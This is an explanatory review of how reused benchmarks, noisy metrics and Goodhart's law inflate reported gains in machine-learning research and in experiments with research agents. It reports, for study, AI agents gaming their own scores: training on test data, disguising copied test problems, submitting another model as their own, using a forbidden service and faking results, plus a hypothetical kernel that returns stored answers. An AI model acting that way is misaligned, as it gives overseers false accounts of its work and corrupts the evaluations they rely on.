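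Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years with less harm than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that this is because successful recipes are simple. In the study, Claude agents improved models on eight tasks, reusing the same validation data to compare attempts. Another model then condensed each winning recipe into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a new agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data alone. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A prompt that short can name an architecture and an optimiser, but has little room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples. Agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

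The result depended on what the agents could see and what the researchers asked them to do. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score regardless of the consequences, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a new agent tried to rebuild the models from short prompts.

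Other studies have found larger losses in ordinary use. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they report. But part of the gap is probably spurious, because choosing by the test score and then counting medals on the same test favours lucky submissions.

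Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, measured how much this kind of luck can matter. They had coding agents write programs that play a game without further help from a language model, then tested every version of each program on game layouts, each fixed by a seed, that the agents had never seen. When they used the same layouts to choose the best earlier version and to score it, that version beat the submitted one by a median of 0.05 on the test's scoring scale, which suggested that the agents had discarded better programs. The difference fell to 0.01 when Huang and Xiao chose the best version on half of the layouts and scored it on the other half.

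The agents themselves were less careful about this. In 65 of 91 sessions on one game, the last check before submission used only seeds the agent had already used. Of the 21 final claims that Huang and Xiao could compare with the exam, 18 were too high, although scores during development were not consistently too high.

To test whether new validation seeds would help, the researchers paused sessions midway and continued each one in two copies, one with its old seeds and one with a new set. With Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and the copy with new seeds outperformed the other in all nine, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear benefit. One had mostly reached the maximum score before the pause, and the other made little use of the validation tool. The experiment therefore shows, for one model on one game, that reusing validation seeds can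 lead an agent to build a worse product as well as overrate it.

Differences in test size explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples for every task. The final checks in Huang and Xiao's sessions typically had between 6 and 138 seeds, depending on the model, and Hu and Tang saw their largest overstatements with 16 questions. The risk is greatest for an agent that can run only a few resource-intensive evaluations.

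### Goodhart's law and its four variants

More seeds and questions don't help when the metric rewards the wrong thing. People usually describe this problem with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect described at the start of this section, in which choosing by an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's errors, as with the best of 100 training recipes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a statistical correction like the one above gives the right expectation. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it is unavoidable. These claims are compatible because scaling every score down by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent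 expects less from the top scorer but still picks it.

In extremal Goodhart, the metric is correlated with the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Among designs people have tried, those with a low loss in a small model may usually do well in a large one too. But an architecture search can reach designs far outside that range, such as networks with very few, very wide layers, where nobody has checked whether this holds. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because the correlation can break down suddenly and with little warning.

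Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a metric by means that bypass the goal. Models that are better at programming tend to score higher on programming benchmarks. But if a developer trains a model on thousands of exercises in one benchmark's format, its score may rise with little effect on its general programming ability. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests.

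Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. The agent needn't be hostile, since whoever set the metric may have created that goal by rewarding a high score. Suppose a company rewards a research agent for writing faster kernels, and the agent writes one that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The measured speed goes up, but the kernel is useless. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the metric's designers didn't intend.

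The harm a flawed metric does depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Timing noise of 2% can put a slightly worse kernel in first place, but a bug that makes a kernel skip its calculation could make it look a thousand times faster. A search that finds such a kernel will choose it over every real improvement.

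### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer. Developers use its score as the reward when they train a language model. As with other model judges, training can raise the score without producing answers that people like more.

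Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the difference without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

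They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. To express how far the optimised model had moved from the original one, they used a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score followed these curves:

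best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers, and choosing from more answers than that gives worse results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

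Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy indicated. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the problem but didn't remove it.

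Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting the training objective for answer length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further a developer can usefully optimise with more data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows with either √(log *M*) or the distance *d*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit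 this formula well and rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, though plain log *M* fits nearly as well. They compare this process to picking the best of many random draws using noisy evidence, as in the earlier example of 100 useless changes.

All of these experiments use a model in place of people, so they leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The 2022 study also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, because its language models were too weak to manipulate the metric. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models could do so. A research agent that can edit its own evaluation harness can give itself any score with a single edit, instead of moving gradually along a curve.

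### What each remedy corrects

The usual remedies work on different parts of the observed gain.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More seeds for every candidate | Luck in training runs, so the search also chooses better | Luck in the test questions; exploits |
| Fresh seeds for the winner | Training luck in the reported gain | The choice of winner; luck in the test questions; exploits |
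| Less feedback from the test | How fast the search adapts to the questions | Luck in training runs; exploits |
| Fresh test questions, scored in the same way | Adaptation to the old questions | Luck in the winner's training run; exploits that work on any questions |
| A better metric | Exploits that the developers know about | Both kinds of luck; exploits that nobody has noticed |

A fresh test mainly makes the reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also had the loop confirm each round's winner on questions not used to choose it that round, but over whole runs this did no better than accepting the top score. A test also stops being fresh once a developer uses its result to decide what to change.

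An exploit can easily pass a fresh test that is scored the same way. A model judge that gives long answers higher scores will do so on new questions too, and a kernel that tampers with the timer will look fast on any input. The developer therefore has to change how the scoring works. For reward models, one option is to collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model several times during optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that this reduces the losses from extremal Goodhart but not those from ordinary noise.

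A better metric can make scores noisier if it costs more per answer, because the developer can then afford to mark fewer answers. Suppose a developer replaces a model judge that marked 5,000 answers as right or wrong with experts who can mark only 50. This may remove the judge's bias towards long answers, but for a model that is right about half the time, the standard deviation of the score rises from 0.7 to 7 percentage points.

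## Re-tests of architecture search and training methods

If choosing by a noisy score inflates results, published gains should shrink when someone measures them again under equal conditions. A fair re-test gives the new method and the baseline the same data, a similar number of weights, and the same effort at tuning (finding good values for settings such as the learning rate). Researchers have re-tested both machine-found architectures and methods that people devised, and in both cases many of the gains were smaller than published, often because the original baseline had poor settings.

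### How early architecture search worked

Architecture search became a mainstream research topic after Zoph and Le (2016) published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* at Google. They trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller output each design as a list of choices from a menu, such as the size and number of filters in each layer of an image classifier. A program then built that network, trained it from scratch and measured its accuracy on validation images. This accuracy was the controller's reward in reinforcement learning.

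Each reward required a full training run. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs (the chips that do the training). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the duration as three to four weeks, which comes to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 days on a single GPU.

The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design. That is a difference of 9 images in 10,000, and later researchers saw the error rate of such networks vary by about 0.1 percentage points between random seeds. Zoph and Le also lowered the error rate of the controller's best design from 4.47% to 3.65% by manually adding 40 filters to every layer.

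A second search produced a larger gain. It designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of the language models that preceded transformers. Those models read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The metric was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 60 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model.

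### An old design with better tuning

Within a year, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) re-tested this cell against two human designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) from 1997 and the recurrent highway network, which had held the record of 66.0. An automatic tuner ran a thousand or more trials to find the best settings for each. The table gives each design's best test perplexity with 24 million weights.

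| Cell | Penn Treebank | Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Zoph and Le's searched cell | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The old LSTM did best on both datasets. A much larger LSTM, with 66 million weights, had scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank in 2014, so tuning and newer training techniques had lowered perplexity by about 20 even in a smaller model, compared with the gain of 3.6 that Zoph and Le credited to their cell.

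After retraining their best models with new seeds, Melis and colleagues treated differences above 1.0 as reliable. By that standard, the LSTM's lead on Penn Treebank is real but depends on using four layers, since the two cells tied with one layer each. On Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the LSTM led by 3.9 even with one layer each. The searched cell may have overfitted to Penn Treebank, where it had been the best of thousands of candidates, but Melis and colleagues wanted results from deeper versions before concluding this. There was also some evidence that the cell transfers to other tasks, because translation quality rose slightly when Zoph and Le put it into a Google translation system tuned for LSTMs, without further tuning.

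### Random search as a baseline

By 2019 researchers had cut the computation needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Many of them used weight sharing: they trained one large network that contained every candidate design, then scored each design with the weights it inherited instead of training it from scratch. Their papers reported that the new methods easily beat random search, but the random searches were tiny. The comparison for ENAS, a leading method, used a single random design, and the comparison for DARTS, another leading method, used 8 for text and 24 for images.

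In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used. One version trained random designs and dropped the weak ones early, which let it try over 300 designs for text and over 700 for images. Another version combined random choice of designs with weight sharing.

| Search method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
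|---|---|---|
| Random search, as the DARTS paper ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

Most of DARTS's apparent advantage disappeared, and random search did slightly better on text. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search on text with new seeds, its perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, worse than that of DARTS. A hand-designed LSTM with a different output layer had already reached 54.4, better than any of the searched cells.

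Li and Talwalkar also checked whether other people could exactly repeat the searches in 12 papers on new search methods from three leading conferences. None of the papers supplied everything needed to do so. Several had released no search code, and the rest left out the random seeds.

### Gains from the menu and the training recipe

Random search does well when nearly every design in the search space is good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random designs from its search space and trained them with its own recipe. They then ran the search eight times and trained the eight resulting designs in the same way, so any consistent difference in accuracy had to come from the search.

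In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. Only one method beat random designs on all five datasets. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while changes to the training recipe, such as training for longer and distorting the training images at random, added over 3 points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the record at the time.

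Yang and colleagues trained 214 designs from one popular search space, and all scored between 96.2% and 97.6%. Using a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the typical score by only 0.18 points. This suggests that the scores depended mostly on the overall layout, which people had fixed in advance. Because the scores differed so little, chance had a large effect on how the designs ranked. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, about a quarter of all pairs switched order.

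Architecture still mattered, but people had already made most of the good design decisions when they defined the search space. A research agent that writes its own code doesn't start with those decisions made, so its designs can be much worse than a random sample from a good search space.

### Transformer changes that people devised

Human designs did little better in re-tests. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published transformer variants in one codebase. They trained the variants at about the size of a baseline with 223 million weights, using the same settings for nearly all of them, and tested them on several language tasks. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, and changes their inventors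 had developed in the same codebase.

Results for activation functions show how easily a method's success can be credited to the wrong part of it. Swish is an activation function found by automated search in 2017. SwiGLU combines Swish with a gate, which multiplies two versions of the layer's input together.

| Activation | Final loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.798 |
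| Gate with GeLU, a different function | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Early in training, the baseline's loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005. Swish alone therefore gave no useful improvement, and the gate accounted for about four fifths of SwiGLU's gain. A researcher who compared only SwiGLU with the baseline could have credited Swish with an improvement that came mostly from the gate.

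Narang and colleagues also re-tested the Evolved Transformer, which came from an architecture search that started from the original transformer. Its loss of 1.863 was worse than the baseline's. It did better than the baseline on a set of language-understanding tasks, much worse at summarising, and about the same at translation.

Fixed settings may favour the baseline, since people have spent years finding settings that suit it. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. They tested only one variant this way, so others might have done better with different settings. Errors in reimplementing the variants are a less likely explanation for their poor results. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said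 it was correct.

Two changes that passed in 2021, SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation, are now part of the standard transformer. The baseline therefore included them when Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline with three seeds and most of the modified models with one, then averaged each model's accuracy over 12 benchmarks. The baseline scored 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

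Of the 19 changes tested, six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell short by as much, and seven were within two standard deviations of it. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62% even if none of the changes works. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. Training with one of these two then broke down at 3 billion weights on all three seeds.

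The study's results are more positive than its title suggests. Seven promising changes completed training at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had shown no clear difference from the baseline at 1.2 billion weights. The seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so one unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they are, but 0.9 points is more than four times the variation between seeds at the smaller size. Several changes that failed the strict test are probably small but real improvements. However, the ranking of the changes at 1.2 billion weights didn't predict their ranking at 3 billion, so a search at the smaller size could have found useful changes without finding the best one.

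Zhao and colleagues also found that a small increase in loss can come with a large drop in benchmark accuracy, which is a problem for any search that uses loss as its metric. Replacing one step of the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from different words, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

### How much faster new optimisers are

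An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into updates to its weights. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, although many papers describe optimisers that are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A speedup of 2 means AdamW needs twice as much training text to reach the same loss.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many of these claims to weak baselines. Several papers had used AdamW with settings from the recipe for the 2020 language model GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than AdamW.

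A comparison could go wrong even when the baseline was tuned. The inventors of an optimiser called Sophia tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with under half a billion weights.

When each optimiser was tuned one setting at a time, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of updating each weight separately. Their speed advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, where Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's. Lion, an optimiser discovered by an automated search, was up to 5% slower than AdamW in some tests and slightly faster in others. Its speed relative to AdamW fell as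 models grew.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage has to shrink. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on networks with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but the speedup quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

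Bad tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one. Tuning every setting on a large model takes too much computing, so researchers extrapolate settings from smaller models. Wen and colleagues did this for their largest models. They checked the extrapolated AdamW settings with a full round of tuning but describe no such check for Muon. Small errors matter because, by Qiu and colleagues' estimate, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing. Both studies contradict the claims of a twofold speedup, but it is unclear whether the remaining gain persists in much larger models. Wen and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, yet the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

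Other comparisons have produced different winners. In one described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Muon was the most consistent, but averaging AdamW's weights over training was also a strong baseline. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between their results and another benchmark's to how much text the model processes between updates. A claim that one optimiser is faster than another therefore needs to state the model size, the amount of training text and how much each optimiser was tuned.

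### Small tests of reasoning

Since 2025 many developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, often testing them on mathematics problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) covers the pitfalls of measuring this progress and ways to make the results reproducible.

Small tests are one such pitfall. The AIME, a US school mathematics competition, is a popular test but has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers each problem once, randomness in its answers alone can give its score a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or up to 13 for the difference between two models. A reported gain of 5 points from one attempt per problem is therefore weak evidence that a training method worked. Averaging 16 attempts per problem cuts these standard deviations to a quarter, but doesn't remove the variation that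 comes from which 30 problems the examiners chose.

### Architecture search by language models

Language models let architecture search go beyond a fixed set of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes ASI-Arch, in which language models propose and program new designs. The paper was originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that defeated the world's best Go players. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it under that title.

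ASI-Arch runs as a loop of four modules: the Researcher, the Engineer, the Analyzer and the Experience Repository. The Researcher reads summaries of past designs, then writes the motivation and code for a new one. Automatic checks send faulty proposals back with specific comments. The loop explores first and verifies afterwards, which is sensible when full tests take a lot of compute.

The paper names two risks that a menu largely prevents. The first is that a single coding mistake can silently corrupt training. For example, if a new layer accidentally lets the model see the word it is supposed to predict, the loss will fall sharply and the design will look like a breakthrough. The second is reward hacking, which is a risk because a design can only be measured indirectly, through a long process of training a model and running benchmarks.

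Yang and colleagues' control needs adapting for a search like this, because there is no fixed set of designs to sample from at random. A close equivalent would be to have the same language model propose designs without seeing any earlier results, then train them with the same recipe. If those designs scored just as well, the gains would come from what the model already knew and not from the search. Without such a control, a good final design is evidence that the whole system works, but not that using earlier results to propose new designs helped.

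*OPTScientist* (2026), a newer project that applies agents to optimisers, includes a useful re-test. It selects an optimiser using a proxy that takes little compute, then compares it with strong baselines by training a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Each run uses the same text in the same order. This can expose a gain that exists only on the proxy. But the comparison uses one main model size and a run of 3,000 steps, so it can't show whether the gain would shrink on larger models or in longer training, as Wen and colleagues found for human-made optimisers.

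### Human research as the standard for agents

Most of the false improvements in these re-tests came from human researchers, who had tuned their own method more than the baseline, compared it with a minimal random search, or reported a single lucky run. Most of these researchers were probably not careless. Melis and colleagues call extra tuning of a new method "nearly unavoidable" during development, because its inventors spend months working on it.

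Published human results are therefore a poor standard for judging agents. Zhao and colleagues count only about five meaningful improvements among the 40 or more changes that Narang and colleagues re-tested in 2021, though many of the others may have helped in their original setting. If one in five of an agent's improvements still worked in a new codebase, the agent might be doing no worse than the researchers whose changes were re-tested. A fair comparison would re-test the agent's and the researchers' changes in the same way.

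Human developers are slow to adopt new methods, which has kept most false improvements out of important models. They kept using AdamW through years of claims about faster optimisers, and they adopted SwiGLU but ignored most other changes to the transformer. An automated agent that immediately builds on every apparent improvement lacks this filter, so its errors can accumulate.

Re-tests are rare partly because they are expensive and bring researchers little credit. Li and Talwalkar's re-test took several months and tens of thousands of dollars, and Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources for the eight extra runs that would have settled four borderline cases. Agents could make re-tests much cheaper, since the protocol is fixed and the scoring is automatic. In 2017, an automatic tuner already did the most laborious part of a re-test by finding the settings with which a twenty-year-old design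 beat its successors.

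## Experiments with agents that optimise a fixed score

Re-tests measure only methods that already exist, so researchers use fixed-score tasks to measure the agents that might invent new ones. The experimenter sets the goal and metric in advance, and the agent tries to raise the score as far as it can. In 2024, human experts still beat agents at these tasks when both had a working day or more. By 2026, an agent was far quicker than a skilled researcher at speeding up training code, but agents still rarely invented methods that beat good published ones.

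### How such an experiment is built

The experimenter supplies a starting codebase, such as a slow training script, and a metric, such as the script's running time. The agent gets a budget of time and compute, for instance ten hours on one GPU, and sometimes a limit on how many versions it may test. An automatic grader scores what the agent submits. The experimenter also needs a human result for comparison, because a 12% speedup might be trivial on one script and impressive on another.

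Some experimenters recruit experts to do the agent's task under the same conditions. This is expensive, so most compare the agent's score with one from a published paper instead, which can be unfair to either side. The published result may have taken months of work, while the agent had a day. But the agent's language model may have been trained on the paper and on later ones that improve on it.

Experiments also differ in what the agent sees while it works. In the strictest designs, it sees only a validation score, and the grader runs a held-out test once at the end. In others, the agent can run the final test at any time, so its best score tends to be too high.

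### Agents and experts over the same hours

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, compares agents directly with people. Its seven research engineering problems include writing a fast kernel, running a scaling-law experiment and fine-tuning an old language model to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's reference solution in 24%.

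The result depended on how much time each side had. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour scores were the best of several separate attempts, so the human score came from the best of four experts, not from one expert working for four days. Two hours is very little time for a person to read unfamiliar code and get an experiment running, which probably explains part of the agents' early lead.

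The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The best guide to newer models is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for a March 2024 model to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. These figures come from a wider set of software tasks, so they can't be treated as RE-Bench scores, but the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has probably gone.

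### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic runs one fixed-score test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

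Like kernel design, this is close to an ideal task for an agent. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the same gain shouldn't be expected in real training. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code used to train large models.

The human figure also covers only how long a person needs to reach 4 times, not how far the same person would get in a week. The test is strong evidence that models improved greatly within a year at this kind of work, and that they now do in one attempt what would take an expert much longer than a day, if the expert could do it at all.

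### Training a model for one benchmark

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this stage on their own. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a target benchmark, ten hours on one GPU and access to the internet, but no starting code or training data. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks. The agent could run the benchmark and read its questions while it worked, but it was not allowed to train on them, change the evaluation harness or submit a different model.

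The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' developers post-trained, scored 51.1%.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
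| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format. On the multiple-choice science questions they scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Putting a few worked examples in a plain prompt, without any training, raised the average from 7.5% to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that by 5.1 points. All of its lead came from the benchmark for function calling (writing a correct command for a software tool), which added about 5.5 points to the weighted average, while the other six benchmarks together subtracted about half a point.

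Function calling is also where agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent trained another small model to 91%, compared with 84%. An agent also won by 33% to 31% on the science questions, but a gap that small could be due to chance on a test with 448 questions. Rank and colleagues point out that the official models have to be good at many tasks, while the agent trained its model for one benchmark. Nobody measured how well the agent's model could still hold a conversation.

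All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second step. The scaffold also had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one.

The best score rose from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2% about six months later. The published results stop in March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview, so they probably understate what the best agents can now do.

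### How agents broke the rules

Rank and colleagues had a model judge read the code from every run and check for test data in the training set or use of a forbidden model. A flagged run received the score of the untrained base model. When they extended the study to more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five of the agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs but still ranked first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

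Some violations were crude. One agent copied the science questions into its training data ten times and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a working model and submitted the official one instead. Other violations were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later, possibly because the rule was no longer in its context.

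The 89% result on function calling calls for some caution because the same agent trained on that benchmark's test data with three of the four base models. This could have been an honest mistake, since the website that hosts the data labels it "train". The 89% run must have passed the judge, or it would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

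### Attempts to beat published results

In other experiments, the agent starts from a paper's code and tries to beat the paper's score. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) contains 48 such tasks. GPT-5 beat the published score in 9.4% of runs with a simple scaffold and in 33.9% with one that explored several solutions and could backtrack. With the second scaffold, increasing the time for each run from six hours to twelve raised the rate to 49.0%. The average gain was about 10%, but most of it came from a few tasks. In six of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time, the agent made no gain on the median task.

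These success rates are probably too high. Any gain over the number in the paper counted, however small, so an agent could succeed by retraining the unchanged method with a lucky seed. The grader also ran an evaluation function that the agent supplied, instead of scoring the agent's predictions on hidden data, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would hold on such data. Checks for faked results flagged up to 48% of runs with the simple scaffold and none with the other.

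In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) hid the test answers from the agents. They gave agents 20 problems from recent papers with no starting code, 24 hours and one GPU. Agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 problems, but only 1.58% of all results did so, and fewer than 60% of runs produced a valid submission. The four wins were on hidden answers, but 14 agents each ran at least ten times per task, which gave every task about 140 chances of a lucky score. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, because their language models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old by 2026, and the pretrained models stored for them to build on dated from 2021 or earlier.

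In a third design, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) deleted the new method from the repositories of five prominent conference papers and kept the baselines. An agent running GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a method that beat the baselines. The papers' experiments were divided into 39 sub-tasks, of which the agent completed 26.5% on average. It beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in one of 15 runs.

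The one success was in explaining the predictions of time-series models. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it surpassed even the withheld human method, but the table shows why that claim is only partly true.

| | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld human method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent won clearly on one metric and fell below the baseline on the other, where higher is better on both, and it won on the average of the two. It could also call the grader while it worked, so this gain had no hidden test either.

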